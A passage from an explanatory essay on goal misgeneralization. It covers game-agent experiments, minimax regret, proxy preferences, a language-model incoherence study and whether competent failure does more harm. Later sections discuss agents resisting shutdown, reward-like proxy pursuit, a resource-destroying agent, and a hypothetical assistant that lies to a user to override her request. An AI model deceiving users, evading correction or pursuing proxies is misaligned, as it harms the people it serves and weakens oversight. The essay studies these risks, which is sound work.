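| Mazes | 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

The agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels failed a third of the new levels. In a later version of the game, a policy that can't see the screen still finishes about half the levels, so these agents had learned little that helped on new ones. Their failures were also incoherent, because when the coin is at the end of the level, an agent can miss it only by dying or running out of time on the way.

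Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, far more than CoinRun seems to need. This made competent failure more likely. If they had moved the coin for an agent trained on 100 levels, it would probably have died much more often before reaching either the coin or the wall.

Training can also become more varied without more levels. With just 500 training levels, agents did better on new levels if the researchers covered parts of the picture with randomly coloured rectangles during training. Making the agent's actions more random helped even more, perhaps because it put the agent in positions it would otherwise seldom have reached.

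### What the change leaves alone

Variety protects a skill only against the kinds of change that the training included. A hundred thousand CoinRun levels contain many arrangements of pits and saws, but presumably all at normal contrast, so when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast, they altered the input to every skill the agent had.

The tests that moved a coin or a piece of cheese, or changed the number of keys, left those inputs familiar. Outside the laboratory, a single change could easily disturb an agent's skills and also separate the proxy from the reward. This could happen when a robot moves to a building with different lighting and layout. If its skills break down there, nobody will find out which goal it would have pursued.

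Chance also affects how a policy fails. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied more than 1,000 maze agents over 10 million test episodes and found that the random seed alone could change an agent's preferences or make it an outlier. Two agents with the same training can therefore respond differently to the same change in their environment.

### How rare can the corrective levels be?

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made competent failure much less common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how small that share can be while still having this effect. It starts with a theorem about ordinary training, which aims to maximize average return.

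Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 100. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best policy's. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. Now suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes the agent meets later, and going to the corner anyway lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time. The average shortfall is then more than 0.45.

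In general, let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the goal, and $\varepsilon$ the shortfall that training tolerates. Let $\beta$ be the share of separating levels after training, and $C$ an amount that pursuing the proxy can lose in each of them. Then

$$\text{if } \alpha \le \varepsilon, \text{ some acceptable policy pursues the proxy and later loses more than } \beta C$$

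The theorem shows only that ordinary training *can* end with such a policy. It doesn't account for what is easy for networks to learn, so we can't use it to judge how likely this is.

The alternative is to train for minimax regret. An agent's regret in a level is how far its return falls short of the best possible. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the mix of levels with the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy that keeps this regret lowest. The policy that always goes to the corner had an average regret of at most 0.01 in the ordinary training mix. The adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which would raise the policy's average regret above 0.5. A second theorem shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return in every mix of levels.

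That guarantee also covers incoherent failure, since a policy that gets stuck in a few unusual mazes has high regret in them. But it holds only if training can include the levels that matter and the reward is correct in those levels.

The researchers tested these ideas in three small gridworlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it usually sits on a dish, which is the proxy. The third is the rebuilt keys-and-chests game. The share of training levels that separated the proxy from the goal ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and every test level separated them.

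With ordinary training, agents in the corner game kept failing until the share reached about 10%, while agents in the dish game stopped failing at about 1%. The failures were competent, because the agents still scored well when judged by the proxy. The threshold may be higher in the corner game because a corner that never moves is an easier target to learn than a dish that does, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

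No program can search every mix of levels, so the regret-based methods approximate the adversary by replaying the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The simpler method can replay only levels that happen to come up, while the other also makes small edits to them.

In the corner game, every version of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of levels separated the proxy from the goal. The editing method, given the exact best return for each level, worked in both cheese games and with keys and chests even when only one level in 100,000 did so. It worked by training on those levels far more often than they would otherwise have come up.

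The methods normally have nothing to find when there are no separating levels. But when edits could move the cheese out of the corner, the editing method prevented the failure even though training started with no separating levels.

The change from one goal to the other was gradual. The researchers placed the cheese on different squares of one maze and recorded where an agent found it. Agents found it on more squares as the share of separating levels rose or the training method improved. An agent between the two extremes goes to the cheese in some places and ignores it in others, much like the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied.

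### Which proxy an agent picks up

When training contains several possible proxies, it would help to know in advance which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young studied this with PPO agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes make 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of these agents, each on a second goal chosen from the eight that were red or black. This added 96 agents, making 108 in total.

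For the test, Brown and Young added one new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

These agents had trained with only one object in the maze, so nothing had taught them how to choose between two. They might have chosen haphazardly, preferring crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, in the way that chess federations rate players. If the scores of objects $A$ and $B$ are $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

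$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Suppose an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring 76% of the time, and the blue ring over a black plus 76% of the time. Scores of 300 for the cross, 100 for the ring and −100 for the plus fit these choices, because a gap of 200 points gives a probability of 76%. The gap between the cross and the plus is then 400 points, so the agent should choose the cross over the plus 91% of the time. If it mostly chose the plus over the cross, no set of scores could fit all three results.

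Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. Excluding pairs that were close to a tie, the predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases. This figure covers nearly 300 agents, including a further set that mostly trained in mazes with an irrelevant second object.

The agents' preferences among unfamiliar pairs were mostly consistent, but that isn't evidence of planning. A network that responds to each object with a certain strength, and moves towards whichever produces the stronger response, would also rank objects consistently.

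The agents also ignored most objects. Brown and Young set the scores so that reaching neither object counts as zero, and the average score was negative. We can't tell from the scores whether an agent that reached neither was wandering, stuck, or avoiding both, so some of these episodes may have been incoherent failures. Agents trained on goals with more colours and shapes pursued more of the objects. Variety in training may therefore make an agent less likely to do nothing useful and more likely to pursue something its designers never intended.

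### Goals left over from earlier training

Agents trained on two goals in sequence kept preferences from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on the red cross alone.

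Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. In a simplified version, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn.

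| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Training needs to add only 1 more, split between red and cross, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Diamonds keep their value because none appear in the second stage. If this agent later had to choose between a black diamond and a black cross, it would favour the diamond, although it had trained on a cross most recently. Psychologists have found something similar in animals, which learn little about a new signal for food when a familiar signal already predicts the food.

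In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in about 79% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 72% for a version given only the last training goal. These figures are for agents whose results were used to fit the model, but its predictions were almost as good for agents left out of the fitting. A version given both goals but not their order did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to matter much less overall than it does in the red diamond example.

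In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. This may be partly because "shape" and "colour" are too broad as categories. Brown and Young used a model to estimate how strongly each feature drives an agent's later choices. Their estimates are 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for both pluses and rings, but only 3.5 for diamonds, which is lower than for blue (4.8) or red (4.5). An agent trained on a red diamond did prefer red things to diamonds. Black scored just 1.6, perhaps because the walls were black too.

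A thin diagonal line that often vanished when the game shrank the picture could well be a weak shape, like the diamond, and bright yellow could well be a strong colour. This is only a guess, because the networks and drawings also differed between the studies. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a different seed could be enough to change a preference. The large number of agents should average out some of that effect.

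### Can the agent tell that something has changed?

An agent that noticed it was in an unfamiliar situation could ask for help before failing in either way. Trinh and colleagues compared several methods for deciding when their CoinRun agent should call on an expert, running each method on 1,000 levels. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins.

Their first set of methods used the agent's own uncertainty. In one, the agent asked for help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds from play on ordinary levels. For example, when they chose a threshold that would make the agent ask in 20% of steps on those levels, it asked in very close to 20% of steps once the coin had moved.

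If moving the coin had lowered the agent's confidence, the agent would have asked more often than that. Its confidence apparently changed little overall, which fits the idea that the inputs to its skills stay familiar in the test.

All five measures of uncertainty that Trinh and colleagues tried led to more coins than playing without help, and none was clearly better than the others. But asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than any of them. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests come throughout the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin, rather than mostly at the right-hand wall.

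The researchers also trained a program to recognise unusual inputs. One version used the image on the screen, and the other used the activity in the agent's penultimate layer. Both did better than the uncertainty measures, but neither clearly beat asking at random. The coin covers very few pixels, so an image with a misplaced coin looks almost normal.

The helper that learned from the picture when to call the expert did far better than all these methods, so better timing was possible. But it had trained on the same change it was meant to detect, and a designer usually can't foresee that change.

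These results suggest that a warning system based on confusion would miss many competent failures. It might do better with incoherent ones. A change of contrast alters the whole image, so a detector of unusual inputs would have much more evidence to use. Trinh and colleagues didn't test that kind of change.

### Inconsistent errors in language models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) expect advanced AI to fail on complex tasks in mostly inconsistent ways, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their conclusion about language models differs from what the game experiments might suggest, which is that better skills make competent failure the more likely kind.

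They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

An incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value near 1 means that nearly all of its error is variance. In the coding tasks, an answer is a record of which tests the model's program passes. If the model's programs pass a given test with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence is $p$. A model whose programs pass the test nine times out of ten therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, while one whose programs pass it once in ten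 has an incoherence of 0.1.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and since surpassed by newer models. They answered questions on science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed software bugs. In every setting, the models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. In one example of this incoherence, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

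Harder questions usually get longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as incoherent as the smaller ones or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than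 they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging 32 would leave about 3% of it. An agent acting in the world can seldom do this, because it can't take an action back and try again. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small variations build up over a long task unless something corrects them. The CoinRun agent can correct for them because it gets a new picture at every step and can respond to the result of its last move.

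The study drew criticism within days. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that readers can easily confuse the technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one, and that the results don't justify conclusions about how hard future systems will be to align. A commenter under the post said that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that sorting questions by the length of the reasoning doesn't establish the conclusion. The comparison within each question answers part of this objection, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model might reason for longer when it is already confused. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the study's single measure also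 combines at least three problems with different causes.

The objection about the word "incoherence" matters most here, because the word is used in two senses. Whether a failure in the games is incoherent depends on whether the agent's skills still work, while the score on this measure depends on whether the same result comes up again. The table shows how a failure can be incoherent in one sense but not the other.

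| | Same result each time | Result varies |
|---|---|---|
| Skills still work | A CoinRun agent always runs past the coin to the wall | A maze agent goes to the cheese on one run and to the corner on the next |
| Skills break down | A rat always runs into the end of the shortened alley | An agent leaves its memorised route and moves at random |

Hägele and colleagues' measure would count the rat's collisions as perfectly systematic, even though its skill has failed, and would make a maze agent that finds its way skilfully on both runs look incoherent.

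The tasks differ as well. Langosco and colleagues deliberately separated a proxy from the reward, whereas Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training objectives for them were not meaningfully wrong. Such tasks give a model less opportunity to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a badly specified training objective would come to account for most of the error as models improve. To compare language models with the game agents, researchers would have to give them tasks in which a familiar proxy no longer leads to success, run each task many times, and score the models' skill separately from their results.

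## Whether competent failure does more harm

CoinRun gives no reward to an agent that falls into a pit or to one that runs past the coin to the end wall, so it can't test the third premise, that incoherent failure does little harm, or at least less than competent failure. In keys and chests, incoherent failure may even be worse, because an agent that collects surplus keys still opens some chests, whereas one that blundered into walls would open hardly any.

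A fair test needs an environment in which an agent can do worse than if it had done nothing.

### Worse than doing nothing

In Shah and colleagues' game with the coloured spheres, each wrong sphere carries a penalty. When the agent's view was upside down, it got stuck, which is close to doing nothing, and doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1. When it followed the misleading bot, it scored well below zero. It kept following the bot even though it could see the rewards it had just received, which gave it the information it needed to stop.

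This is direct evidence that competent failure can do more harm than incoherent failure in the same agent. However, the bot followed the worst possible order, so the agent's skill took it into many wrong spheres. If the agent had instead learned to stand in a corner, its skill would have done no more harm than getting stuck.

In another experiment, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually about ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees stopped growing back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree.

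The skilled agent destroyed the trees that its later reward depended on, while the unskilled agent did no damage. This harm is more serious than a low score. An agent that misses a coin can start again in the next level, but no amount of further learning would bring back the trees.

### The argument about arbitrarily bad states

Langosco and colleagues write that an agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, citing a theoretical result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In that paper, a robot's designer cares about $L$ features of the world but gives the robot an objective that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature $k$ has a lowest possible level, $b_k$.

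Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some final state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every feature } k \text{ that the objective leaves out}$$

The proof is that if any of a feature left out of the robot's objective remained, the robot could trade some of it for more of a feature in the objective, so it wouldn't have finished optimizing.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is their sum. Limits on people's attention keep the sum of the four values' squares at or below 100. Suppose none of the four can fall below 0, and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Its objective includes only the first two. If it raises them together, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the total is 20, the highest possible.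 But it can still increase revenue and engagement, so it continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, less than at the start.

The loss is modest in this example because the left-out features can't go below 0. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. At least one left-out feature must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, the robot eventually brings the total value below any given level, whichever features its objective includes.

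The theorems concern an objective that a designer supplies, whereas the agents in the games learned a wrong goal during training. That difference may not matter much, since the effects of pursuing a goal don't depend on where it came from. A more important difference is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the robot maximizes its objective by whatever means necessary. The CoinRun agent goes right until something stops it, and the maze agent reaches a corner and has nothing more to gain. Neither uses up anything that people value. The agent that collects surplus keys comes closer to doing so, because collecting them takes time away from opening chests, but the keys soon run out.

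The result also depends on nobody intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can keep gaining value by regularly giving the robot a new objective covering the features that matter most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. They add that the robot must not hinder these updates.

A newer result makes the contrast with incompetence explicit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two agents that know nothing of what people want. One acts at random. The other understands its environment perfectly and pursues an arbitrary objective. They study settings in which the first is useless but safe, while the second does far worse. To keep a highly capable agent above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, its objective must then contain a certain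 amount of information about people's real preferences:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. For any single outcome, a capable agent's average chance of bringing it about is at most $p$. If the threshold is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.01, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, because it has to rank a great many outcomes correctly in case the best ones are unattainable.

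The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, except possibly those in a group of similar outcomes. It also assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy for its objective. Marklund and colleagues note that real systems usually run with fixed weights once deployed, so they aren't explicitly optimising anything. The paper leaves to future work the question of when such systems are safe. All the agents in the three main games are systems of this kind.

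### When incompetence is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues illustrate safe incompetence with a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which would probably fall over and lie there. They also imagine an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. A system that acted at random would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because even writing a change that the operators accepted would take considerable skill. A very capable system that aimed to reduce the number of outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and risk a huge blackout.

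In the grid example, though, some of the safety comes from the people who would reject bad changes. Random commands sent straight to the grid's switches could do a lot of damage.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen without an effective check. A test car running Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The person supervising the car was looking at a phone.

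Nothing in this account suggests that the system was pursuing a wrong goal. It failed at recognition and prediction. A car that failed competently, by driving carefully to the wrong address, would have braked for her. The fallen robot is harmless because it can no longer act, but this car could still hold its lane and speed.

Incoherent failure can cause harm, and it isn't always less harmful than competent failure. The damage depends on what the system controls, which of its skills fail, and whether anyone can step in. The argument that competent failure is worse is strongest for harms that take many coordinated steps, since an incompetent system is very unlikely to complete them all by accident.

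### Three meanings of "competent"

An agent might be competent in that its learned skills still work after a change. It might also find new ways to pursue its proxy when the usual ones aren't available, or resist correction, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The three games provide very different amounts of evidence about these abilities.

| Game | Learned skills still work | Finds new means to the proxy | Resists correction |
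|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Yes | Little evidence: it crosses new levels with practised moves | Not tested |
| Mazes | Yes | To a limited extent: it finds routes through new mazes | Not tested |
| Keys and chests | Yes, except when it chases the key icons | To a limited extent: it finds routes to keys in new mazes | Not tested |

A route through an unfamiliar maze is a new means only in a weak sense, because it combines familiar moves in a new order. To find a new means in a stronger sense, the agent would have to do something that had never helped before, such as moving an obstacle. The CoinRun agent did pass through a wall that had always been solid, but only by continuing to move right. The agent that chased the key icons found no new means and kept trying one that couldn't work.

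The games can't show whether an agent would resist correction, because none of its actions can affect its weights, its reward function or the researchers' ability to stop the program. Mini and colleagues could often redirect their maze agent by changing a single activation, and the agent had no way to prevent this.

Model-free training could still produce some resistance to shutdown. CoinRun agents avoid enemies because touching one ends the level before they reach the coin. If the game had also included a supervisor that ended levels early and could be dodged, PPO would have reinforced dodging it. An agent could learn this without any concept of a supervisor, but it would have no particular reason to avoid an off switch that it first encountered after training.

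Some of the most alarming claims about competent failure rely on the second and third abilities. Langosco and colleagues suggest that highly advanced systems with a wrong goal might deceive their operators or prevent a shutdown. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but the assistant gets her to agree to a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It has found a new means, lying, and used it to overcome a correction. Nothing comparable happened in the games, where agents kept their old skills and used them to pursue a proxy goal. The imagined failures would require this too, but they would also require much more.

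### Why a planner might be worse

A planner is clearly better at finding new ways to reach its goal. It can use its model to work out where an untried sequence of actions would lead, while model-free training can directly reinforce only what the agent has already done. A planner could also foresee that a switch would stop it from reaching its goal, and avoid the switch the first time. Hubinger's view that serious danger requires internal optimisation is easiest to defend for abilities like these.

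In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a policy that plans with two learned models. One predicts the situation an action will lead to, and the other predicts the reward that situation brings. Improving the first model should make the policy less likely to fail through incompetence. But if the second model is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make things worse, because the policy now plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

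Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the planner predicts each one correctly with probability $q$. If one wrong prediction ruins the plan, the expected harm from pursuing a wrong goal is

$$q^{20}\,h_{\text{success}} + (1-q^{20})\,h_{\text{botched}}$$

where $h_{\text{success}}$ is the harm done by achieving the wrong goal and $h_{\text{botched}}$ is the harm done by a failed attempt. Raising $q$ from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from 12% to 82%. If a botched attempt is harmless, the expected harm becomes nearly seven times as large. If a botched attempt does more damage than success, as it might with a car, the better model reduces the expected harm even though the goal is still wrong. So the argument of Ngo and colleagues depends on competent failure being the more harmful kind in the case at hand, and doesn't establish that it is.

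Strong optimisation can also magnify a small error in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that slightly reward something useful only as a means. Suppose an agent can earn 0.01 per step by staying with the means, or 100 by achieving the end, but must then spend 100,000 steps returning to where it can try again. Staying with the means earns ten times as much per step on average, so an agent that maximises this objective never achieves the end. The key-collecting agent was less extreme, since it did open some chests. A planner that gave keys a small value of their own might neglect the chests completely if collecting keys earned more per step than opening chests.

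Planners can fail incoherently too. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied planners that generate intermediate targets and try to reach them. In one game, the agent has to find a sword and a shield among pools of lava before it can defeat a monster. About 3% of the targets that one planner generated could never occur in the game. Another 5% or so were situations the agent could no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up, since the agent can't drop it. Planners that treated these targets as reachable often behaved erratically.

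Zhao added a component that learns to estimate whether a target is reachable, so that planners can reject impossible ones. The planners then chose fewer impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar levels. The component helps because the planners' final goal, defeating the monster, is the right one. If the goal were wrong, the same component might make planners better at pursuing it, as Ngo and colleagues' argument suggests.

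Model-free training doesn't make a system safe, even if planners are more dangerous. Ngo and colleagues assume that very advanced AI will come from a large network trained first on existing data and then by model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human feedback. They note that developers used elements of this approach to build GPT-4. "Model-free" therefore covers both a small network that plays CoinRun and some of the most capable systems built so far. Ngo and colleagues also think a network trained this way could learn to plan internally, though they consider it an open question how far existing networks do so.

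### How to compare them

The game experiments on competent failure don't settle whether planners do more harm, because Langosco and colleagues trained only model-free agents. Zhao's experiments on impossible targets don't settle it either, because they compare planners with and without the extra component. A direct test would give a planner and a model-free agent the same proxy and compare the harm they do.

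Researchers could train both kinds of agent in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, until the two kinds earned about the same reward. They would then move the cheese and keep only the agents that still went to the corner. Otherwise, a difference in harm might mean only that one kind of agent had learned the proxy less often.

Both agents would also spend time in separate rooms where pulling a lever opens a wall but earns no reward. The planner's model could learn what the lever does, but nothing would train PPO to pull it more often. In the test mazes, a wall would block the way to the corner. Pulling a lever would open the wall but also break something valuable, and the agent would lose 10 points. It would also lose a point for each smaller object it knocked over in the corridors. An agent that stood still would score 0.

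If the planner pulled the lever and the model-free agent stopped at the wall, the planner would have done more harm by finding a new way to reach the same proxy. But the model-free agent might stumble around and knock over a dozen small objects, doing more harm than the planner. The researchers could repeat the test with more and less accurate versions of the planner's model to see whether better predictions increase the damage. To test resistance to correction, they could add a switch on the usual route that freezes the agent, and a longer route that avoids it. Neither agent should have encountered the switch before while pursuing a reward, because the model-free agent could then have learned to avoid it by trial and error.
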